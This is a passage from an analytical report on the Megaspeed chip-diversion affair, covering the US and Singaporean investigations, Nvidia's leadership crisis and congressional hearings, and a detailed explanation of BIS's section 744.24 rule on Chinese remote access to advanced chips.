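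Megaspeed told the *Times* that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including American export controls. After Bloomberg's article, it issued a statement denying any part in illegal deliveries.

### The American investigation

In a one-page joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents checked Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

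In October 2025, Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. Its officials also said that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months under the "no sell" list. It may have kept quiet because a criminal investigation was under way, but readers would have thought that a customer in good standing had simply stopped buying.

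According to the same three people, US officials told Nvidia about their concerns after the September 2024 visit. Megaspeed still received roughly another billion dollars of Nvidia hardware after that by the *Times*' count, and probably much more by Bloomberg's. Commerce Department officials had seen the boxes themselves, but the department is not known to have restricted Megaspeed during those months. In May 2025, the month investigators asked Nvidia for its records, photographers saw Jensen Huang and Alice Huang leaving a Taipei restaurant after a business dinner with other AI suppliers.

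### The Singapore investigation

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. They were checking whether anyone had made false declarations about servers, which is a crime under Singaporean law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. In March its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said servers in a related fraud case "may contain Nvidia chips", Fortune (2025) reported.

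The Ministry of Home Affairs said the companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

Press reports said police detained Alice Huang. Crypto News Navigator wrote that this was for questioning, that police also restricted her travel, and that she was no longer in custody. The ministry does not mention an arrest or detention. It says police interviewed her on 24 June 2025, the day of the American check, and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore and might not have come back. The two versions are compatible if "detained" means only that police held her for an interview. The ministry also says Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

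Police kept the passport for eight months. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence relating to the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. For this, they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

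The finding of insufficient evidence does not clear her, because the police were missing records they had asked for. They wanted information about Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to their inquiries, but the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Singaporean officials asked American authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. By 12 November 2026 they had still received little. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) also reports this complaint. US prosecutors were probably preparing their own Supermicro case during part of this period and may not have wanted to share evidence, though neither government has given that as the reason.

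The two countries' accounts also conflict on when they first discussed Megaspeed. The *Times*' sources said US officials raised their concerns with Singapore after the September 2024 visit. The ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on the day of the June 2025 check. Singapore's account is on the record, but it also suits a government that would not want to appear to have ignored a warning.

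### Teter, Kessler and the pause at Commerce

The most serious allegation about the investigation concerns Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. He oversees its legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025, while BIS agents were investigating one of Nvidia's customers. The investigators were then told to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave that order, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026).

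*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises related emails reported by the *New York Times*. In August 2025 Teter wrote to the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Within hours he told them to follow procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and it did.

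The email from Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, is troubling because it reportedly invoked the agents' own boss, whose bureau also decides Nvidia's export licences. An agent who gets an email like that may reasonably wonder about the consequences of refusing. Contacting the agents was not improper in itself, since they had asked Nvidia for records three months earlier and lawyers routinely discuss such requests with investigators.

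If Bloomberg's account is right, the restriction on contact was a bigger problem than the emails. Nvidia's sales records were an obvious way to find out where the chips had gone, but investigators would have needed a political appointee's approval to request more of them. Officials could defend such an order as preventing further irregular contact. The credibility of that defence depends on who gave the order and whether Kessler ever turned down a request, neither of which is public.

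Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" and has been "aggressively enforcing its rules", according to Public Trust Tracker. In their joint statement, the two departments promised to correct inaccurate reporting but did not say which reports were wrong or mention Teter, Kessler or a pause. They presented the handover to the Justice Department as the next step after the June check.

That explanation could be true even if every detail about Teter is also true. Prosecutors often ask another agency to hold back so that two sets of investigators do not question the same witnesses. The timing that Stanciuc describes does not show that Teter's approach caused the pause, and the criminal case carried on. A source told CBS News in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that investigators turned to the FBI because chip-smuggling cases "died inside Commerce".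 Insiders in the article blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies. If the Megaspeed agents turned to the FBI for the same reason, the handover may even have kept the case going.

The pause could still have done harm, because Commerce has powers that prosecutors lack, such as putting a company on the entity list without a trial. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). The date of the Justice Department's request would help settle this, because the case for interference would be much weaker if prosecutors had decided to take over before Teter wrote his first email.

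### Where the cases stand

In the United States, the Justice Department still leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, working with BIS. It has announced no charges in the case, although the two departments said in their joint statement that seventeen people had been charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a subpoena compels a company to provide evidence without accusing it of a crime. House members questioned Nvidia's Tim Teter on 2 December. According to one chairman, Jensen Huang had named Teter the day before as the executive with final responsibility for export compliance.

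Singapore police will not investigate Alice Huang further unless new evidence turns up, but they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began in February 2025. Singapore has charged four other people and four companies over server sales and related offences. Each offence carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

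## How Nvidia, Congress and the Trump administration responded

Nvidia opened its own investigation on Sunday 8 November, ten days after the first *Times* report. By the time Huang appeared before Congress in December, he had lost and regained his job, and the company's investigators had announced no findings.

### Nvidia's investigation

The board gave the inquiry to a committee of independent directors, assisted by outside lawyers. Nvidia did not name the committee's members in its announcement. It attributed the inquiry to "recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and said the board had confidence in him.

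That brief is fairly narrow and treats Huang as the victim from the start. The directors did not mention Megaspeed's chips or ask whether Nvidia's compliance staff had missed something.

Huang had by then acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with a business executive. He emailed employees the same day, in a message Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife and had "fallen short" of his responsibility to his colleagues. He did not name the woman, and his only response to the espionage reports was a promise to cooperate with the investigation.

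Nvidia announced that its independent directors hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, on 10 November. Kim was formerly the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, as acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York. As a private lawyer, he cannot subpoena Alice Huang, and he can see the classified surveillance of her only if the government shares it.

Nvidia had no board chair or chief compliance officer at the time, according to *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). That left compliance with Teter, the general counsel.

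### The resignation

The board's confidence in Huang lasted four days. On 11 November the *Times* reported Huang's second alleged affair, with an executive who reported directly to him. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia was preparing to fire Huang, and the directors met late into the night without announcing a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*).

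The next day Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. The board began looking for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company. Harvey C. Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure. In its announcement, the company thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" and did not mention the affairs or the investigation. It is unclear whether he left voluntarily. Nvidia called it a resignation, but a photo caption in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes him as having been "removed". The Journal's report of a plan to fire him also suggests that he may have had little choice.

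The second alleged affair may have mattered more to the directors than the first. They could not judge a claim based on classified surveillance, but a chief executive's relationship with someone whose pay and promotion he controls is an ordinary problem for a board, whether or not Chinese intelligence was involved.

Nvidia had already lost about $600 billion in market value since announcing the investigation, Stanciuc reported, and its shares fell as much as another 10% on the news of Huang's departure. Huang kept about 3.6% of the company, a stake worth roughly $144 billion at a valuation of $4 trillion.

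### The reinstatement

Five days after the resignation, Nvidia ruled out Huang's return. On 23 November it announced that its directors had voted unanimously to bring him back as president, chief executive and board member.

This time the company gave reasons, saying that after a series of meetings with Huang, the board was "satisfied" with his "candor and ability to lead". It said the board was also confident, based on input from "senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk.

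The remark about candour is the closest Nvidia has come to explaining the resignation. Directors would be unlikely to vouch for a man's honesty unless someone had doubted it. Less than a month earlier, Huang had told Bloomberg that his dealings with Alice Huang were "completely normal".

The board reinstated Huang as chief executive before Kim had reported his findings. It promised that Kim's investigation would "proceed to conclusion", but his clients have already declared Huang safe. If Kim finds that Huang did disclose something sensitive, the directors will have to explain why they didn't wait.

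The board relied on the government instead, and Nvidia did not identify the officials or describe what they had told the board. Mollman, in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, cites a Semafor report that Trump personally dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* that the vote came on the Sunday evening. CBS News reported in *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* that administration officials had spent that weekend planning his return and offering the company assurances.

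Trump told CNBC that the directors had asked for an assurance about the national security threat and that the administration had given one, "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot". That is a large qualification, because federal investigators were still at work.

Trump also claimed that the government "has no reason to believe" Huang's return is a security risk, CBS News reported in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them"*. The board had used the same phrase on 8 November, before its investigators had looked at anything. Such an assurance is useful evidence if it comes from people who have seen the intelligence, but nobody has said whether the officials who reassured the board had seen the surveillance of Alice Huang or told the board about it.

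Some of the changes made in Huang's absence remained after he returned. Jones stayed on as chair. A new committee of independent directors oversees trade compliance and national security risks, and it is hiring its own lawyers. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of the board. That reporting line could matter more than the title, because it lets the officer raise a concern about the chief executive without going through him.

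### Congress

On 5 November, before Jensen Huang had admitted anything, three House Republican committee chairmen wrote to him: John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. They asked for a joint closed-door briefing on 18 November about his dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's defences against espionage, and gave him until 11 November to accept or offer another date, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026).

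The day after that deadline, the chairmen wrote to Huang again, now addressing him as Nvidia's former chief executive. They sent similar letters to Teter and Kessler. They also used the affair to press Congress to pass four bills as part of the annual defence policy act, including a Remote Access Security Act, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

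Huang agreed to testify only after Republicans threatened him with a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. The agreed date was 1 December. He had not accepted the original date, which would have had him answering questions about Chinese espionage on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting.

A fourth Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked for briefings from Kress, Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 November, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. In his letter to Nvidia, Guthrie raised the question of whether the company had complied with export law, which the board had left out of its announcement.

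On 24 November, Gregory Meeks, Frank Pallone, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on four House committees, wrote to Trump to ask when he first learned of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, who told him and what he did about it. They also asked whether anyone was investigating the relationship or Huang's lobbying, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026).

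Their most useful request was for all communications between the administration and Nvidia's board from 12 to 23 November. Those records could show what the directors were told before they voted. But the minority party in the House cannot issue subpoenas on its own, so Trump could ignore the letter.

#### Huang's testimony

The closed-door interview on 1 December lasted about 12 hours. Huang told the lawmakers that he did not believe the Chinese woman he had had a relationship with was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). This could mean that he still does not believe it, which would dispute the reported intelligence finding, or only that he did not believe it at the time, which Trump had already said on his behalf in November.

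In his opening statement, Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). This is better evidence than the company's earlier denials because it came from Jensen Huang himself and he faced the committees under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). But "confidential" may not cover his impressions of Trump's thinking on chips.

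When lawmakers asked about the extent of his dealings with Alice Huang, Jensen Huang repeatedly answered that he did not know or could not recall. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes him as "largely evasive". Moolenaar said afterwards that Jensen Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit", and Mast accused him of "willful blindness".

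Michael McCaul, another House Republican, had gone further, calling Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage". That goes beyond anything officials are reported to have alleged about him. The wilful blindness that Mast alleges would be a failure of judgement.

Members of both parties left Jensen Huang's interview worried about how the administration was handling the chip trade with China, according to Fadel and Ruwitch's *Lawmakers describe closed-door testimony by Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) reported that the two House committees that ran the interview had released the transcript by 4 December.

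Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR reported that he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China.

Huang's admission makes it harder for Nvidia to treat diversion as a problem that its own checks would catch. But he was speaking of smuggling in general and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, so his words do not establish that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

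Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Other senators accused him of misleading investors and lying to the public (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). The accusation about investors could be more dangerous for Nvidia than Britt's criticism, because securities law penalises false statements that matter to shareholders, while poor judgement is usually not an offence.

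Huang also disclosed that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. He said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board. Pete Ricketts, another Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors, who could testify about what those officials told them.

### Bessent, Lutnick and the missing ban on Megaspeed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at the White House on Thursday 5 November, the day the three chairmen first wrote to Huang. He demanded to know why the United States had not already banned sales of advanced chips to the company, according to Swanson and Mickle (2026), in *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair*, a *Times* report. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, placed the exchange in the Situation Room, the White House's secure conference suite.

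Lutnick replied that Commerce could now move quickly to restrict Megaspeed. This was more than two years after a BIS official first saw the boxes in Johor. Swanson and Mickle reported that the idea had already come up at a meeting of cabinet deputies, where Kessler, who runs export controls, put off acting and said the decision belonged to his boss, Lutnick.

The story comes from people who were briefed on the exchange and may not have been in the room, and it flatters Bessent. Still, his question was fair. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but a government ban would have bound every American supplier, including Aivres, which had sold Megaspeed most of its Malaysian equipment.

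Lutnick may have had a better reason for waiting than the one his colleagues leaked. The Justice Department had asked Commerce to pause its work on the case, and officials may have worried that a public ban would disrupt a criminal investigation. But secrecy was a weak reason to wait, because Megaspeed had known since the American check in June 2025 that it was under scrutiny.

Commerce has publicly defended its enforcement, but senators want to hear from Lutnick himself. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, Mollman and Feldman reported.

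### What Trump knew and what he owns

Trump's account of the intelligence warning has shifted away from denial. On 31 October he said he "didn't know about the specific thing". According to the letter from the four Democrats, he has since said the risks "could have been mentioned" but "didn't make much of an impact on me".

The Democrats say Trump was warned in May 2026, while the *Times* reported in October that he had been briefed roughly a year earlier. Either officials raised the matter with him more than once or one of the dates is wrong. In both accounts, he had heard something about it by 8 October, when he presented Huang with the National Medal of Science. Huang apparently also remains on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

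Trump's own Nvidia shares, which press reports have valued at up to $62 million, complicate his administration's response. Federal officials disclose their investments in broad ranges, so a figure like this is usually the top of a range, and the actual value could be much lower. The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, exempts the president. The *Times* has also counted a dozen ties between Trump's family and Nvidia, Stanciuc reported.

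Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. A $62 million holding would have gained about $19 million that day. The rise followed a decision for which Trump claimed credit and his administration had supplied the security assurance.

Trump also had a public reason to intervene. By the Friday before the reinstatement, the slide in Nvidia's shares had helped wipe out the Nasdaq's gains for the year, Tangermann wrote. A president could reasonably worry about that without owning any Nvidia shares. Asked whether the slide had influenced him, Trump answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term," according to Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

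There is no public evidence that Trump's own shareholding influenced him. White House communications director Steven Cheung told Newsweek that Trump had been "totally involved" in a "great decision" by the board. "We have to protect our geniuses," Cheung said, without mentioning the shares.

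## How the rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips

On 16 November, BIS released a rule aimed at businesses that fill data centres outside China with American chips and rent them to Chinese companies, as Megaspeed appears to have done. BIS had held for almost eighteen years that renting out computing power is not an export.

### The gap

BIS took that position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion dealt with grid and cloud computing, in which a customer sends work to distant machines and gets the results back. The machines stay where they are, so no controlled item reaches the customer. BIS similarly allowed an American company to let foreigners use a program on its server, as long as they could not download it and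 received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The 2022 chip controls made these old opinions more important, because a Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could still rent them in Malaysia. By August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia's chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a Chinese AI model called Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

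BIS put a licence requirement on the chips that make remote rental possible, but did not declare the rental itself an export. Wiley concluded that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Two other descriptions of the rule slightly overstate its effect: McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described it as closing this loophole, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) described it as treating remote access as an export.

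BIS probably took this indirect route because of doubts about its powers. A widely perceived gap in its authority over cloud computing helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access directly, and is one of the four that the three House chairmen wanted in the annual defence act.

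The indirect restriction does not cover data centres in the United States. If a company in Texas buys chips from Nvidia and installs them there, there is no export, even if the user is in Shanghai. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies could still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

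One argument for allowing this is that American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas and prosecute its owner far more easily than they can in Johor. But a Chinese developer gets the same computing power from either place, and BIS justified the rule by citing what Chinese developers could do with that power.

### Who needs a licence

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It is an end-use control, meaning that the need for a licence depends on how an item will be used as well as on what it is. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company from China or another listed country. BIS set "significant" at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

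Whoever supplies the chips or changes their use must get the licence. That could be Nvidia, a server maker, a distributor or the data centre's operator. The Chinese customer does not have to apply.

An export sends an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia. The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country, so it can happen without anyone moving the chip. This definition allows BIS to apply the rule to a data centre that received its chips lawfully and later takes on Chinese customers.

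The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". According to a footnote, SI stands for "Super Intelligence", and the change follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips of the kind that BIS was already controlling, although researchers normally reserve the term "super intelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

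#### What counts as knowledge

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a new company with no track record and mostly Chinese customers orders 10,000 chips, a supplier that doesn't ask who will use them could still have "knowledge" in the legal sense.

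A supplier that asks good questions but is given convincing lies is in a much better legal position. According to Morrison Foerster, its liability depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If the operator lied, the legal risk falls on the operator.

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. The January 2026 rule already required exporters of H200s to China to list remote users.

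#### Which chips

Section 744.24 covers chips that BIS classifies under the code 3A090, computers and servers that contain them, classified under 4A090, and related software and technology. It also covers equipment that BIS lists under other codes, for instance because it encrypts data, if it contains chips above the same limits. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory shipped separately, although this memory has its own entry under 3A090.

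BIS set the main limit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). A data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in 3A090.a, the stricter of two classes. Some less powerful chips also fall within 3A090 if their performance per unit of area is high enough. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the B200's is more than seven times.

A manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. Export rules often include a *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made items with only a small share of American content from US jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster reported that companies may not rely on this allowance if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips are for a prohibited use.

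#### Which customers

Section 744.24 applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which includes China. For export control purposes, China includes Hong Kong. BIS used the same test for physical sales in its October 2023 rule, and now applies it to the data centre's customers as well as to the buyer of the chips.

Under section 744.24, it would matter less who really owned Megaspeed. Even an entirely Singaporean data centre company could need a licence because of whom it serves.

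The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so a Chinese company cannot have a Singaporean reseller rent the chips and pass on the login. Nor does it help to use a subsidiary in Singapore, because the test applies to the parent company. Moving the real headquarters to Singapore might work. The test as BIS describes it depends on where a company is run from, so a start-up with Chinese founders and investors could pass if its head office had really moved. Because the rule gives such companies a new reason to leave China, BIS also has a new reason to doubt that they have done so.

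### Counting to 12 million

The export regulations give an exact formula for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so datasheet figures usually include the doubling already. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them produces.

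In its datasheets, Nvidia often advertises a speed that its chips reach only with "sparse" data, where the chip can skip some of the zeros. This is typically double the ordinary, "dense" speed, which the regulations use. An operator who used the advertised figure would think it could rent out only half as many chips as the rule allows.

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000. An operator calculates the aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip. The licence application instructions on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, use the same method.

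- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 757 chips stay under the threshold and the 758th crosses it.
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 333 chips stay under and the 334th crosses.

Nvidia's partners commonly sell both chips in servers of eight. In whole servers, the limit is 94 with H200s or 41 with B200s.

The threshold applies to the computing power that listed customers get, and the data centre itself can be much bigger. Take an operator in Johor with 2,000 B200s. It rents 300 to a company in Shenzhen, which comes to 10,800,000 TPP, and the rest to Malaysian and Japanese customers. Section 744.24 does not require a licence for this. If the Shenzhen company asks for 50 more, the total rises to 12,600,000 and the operator needs a licence before it agrees. (Malaysia is also one of five countries for which BIS introduced a separate licence requirement in the same rule.)

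The rule is less clear about operators with several Chinese customers. In the preamble, BIS refers in one place to significant computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country and in another to significant volumes for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, an operator could rent 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups. If it applies to their combined total, renting to the second start-up would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from everyone else's, and companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how computing power is added up.

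### What a Chinese company could still rent

Developers of leading models rarely publish how many chips they used, so the comparisons here rely on older models and one reported project. Each multiple is relative to the 12,000,000 threshold.

| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H200s or 333 B200s | just under 12 million | just under 1 |
| 2,048 H800s, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 | about 32 million | 2.7 |
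| 36,000 B200s, ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia | about 1.3 billion | 108 |
| 100,000 H100s, the initial size of the cluster xAI used for Grok 3 | about 1.6 billion | 132 |

The threshold is very low for training a model that competes with the best. Leading models released since Grok 3 came out in February 2025 have probably needed more computing power than it did. The new threshold is also less than half the allowance in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let exporters send each end user outside China up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H200s. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a US government notice to exporters, described even that larger amount as "well below" what training the most advanced models requires.

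TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a Chinese company may use at once, but not for how long. A company could still train a useful model by running fewer chips for longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. At the same efficiency, 757 H200s would finish in about five months. V3 was impressive when it came out, but it was nearly two years old when the rule took effect, and a company that spent five months reproducing it would fall further behind.

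The 41 eight-chip B200 servers under the threshold could still run finished models. Each server has about 1.4 trillion bytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters if each parameter takes up one byte. Together, the servers could therefore run 41 copies of a model that large and serve many users. They could also fine-tune existing models and run small research experiments.

BIS wrote that it wanted to keep Chinese companies from accessing enough computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. Based on these numbers, the threshold restricts training much more effectively than running.

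#### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centres" together when applying the threshold, so an operator cannot multiply its allowance by dividing one cloud among several sites, for example with 333 B200s rented in each of ten buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links.

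But a Chinese company could presumably rent from ten unrelated operators. This would help it more with running a finished model than with training one. When a company trains a model across thousands of chips, the chips must exchange results constantly, which they cannot do across ten unconnected sites. If the company connected the sites itself, it might turn them into linked data centres and cross the threshold. Copies of a finished model can run at separate sites because each can answer its own users without the others.

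According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models overseas. That would fit the rule, which makes training overseas harder than running models there. They would then have to train on Chinese chips, any H200s Beijing lets in, and smuggled hardware.

### After the chips arrive

Before the rule, a data centre company could truthfully tell its supplier that all its customers were Malaysian, take delivery of the chips, and sign up a Chinese tenant the following month. Under Section 744.24, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence before the data centre begins to provide computing power above the threshold to a listed customer.

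The requirement applies however many times the chips are resold and, as Morrison Foerster explained, whether or not their current holder took part in the original sale. A company that buys used B200s from a bankrupt data centre is bound by it, even if it has never dealt with Nvidia.

This part of the rule comes closest to regulating the rental itself, and it is hard to enforce because counting chips does not reveal a new customer.

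#### How BIS will decide

BIS will review applications case by case, whereas the H200 rule of January 2026 kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. A Chinese company that tried to buy a thousand H200s for use in Norway would therefore probably be refused, while a Norwegian company that applied to rent it the same chips would get a case-by-case review.

BIS may have intended this. A Norwegian operator can cut off a customer that breaks the licence conditions, but it is hard to take chips back from their owner. The looser standard also lets the administration grant few or many licences without amending the rule, as it did with the H200. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so officials outside BIS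 may well want a say in how many licences it grants.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video in a feed or suggests products in an online shop. BIS says it left them out because these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption matters because some of the biggest Chinese customers for computing power run recommender systems. ByteDance needs chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, and Alibaba needs them to recommend goods. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted consumer services in many countries, though those services have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. BIS's preamble mentions no limit on the number of chips a recommender system may use.

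But ByteDance and Alibaba also develop some of China's leading AI models, and a B200 used to recommend videos can also be used to train a chatbot. The two kinds of work have become more alike, since companies now build some recommender systems from the same sort of large neural network that powers a chatbot. If ByteDance told an operator in Malaysia that 20,000 chips were for TikTok's feed, the operator would need a way to check. It could look at how ByteDance connects the chips and how heavily it uses them, but customers often encrypt their work, and few would want an operator to inspect it.

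An operator can apply the threshold by counting chips and identifying customers, but to apply an exemption based on use, it has to know what customers are doing with the chips, which cloud companies generally promise not to look at.

### The 90-day deadline

Some data centres were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule on 19 November. To continue, they must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions".

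That threat is unusual, because one would expect BIS to write that an operator who missed the deadline had broken the law and would have to pay a penalty. The 2009 opinion probably explains why it didn't. If the chips arrived before the rule and the operator keeps renting them to the same tenant, there may be no new export, re-export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS can certainly control the operator's next delivery, though. An operator will therefore have to take the deadline seriously if it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but has less to lose if it already has all the hardware it needs.

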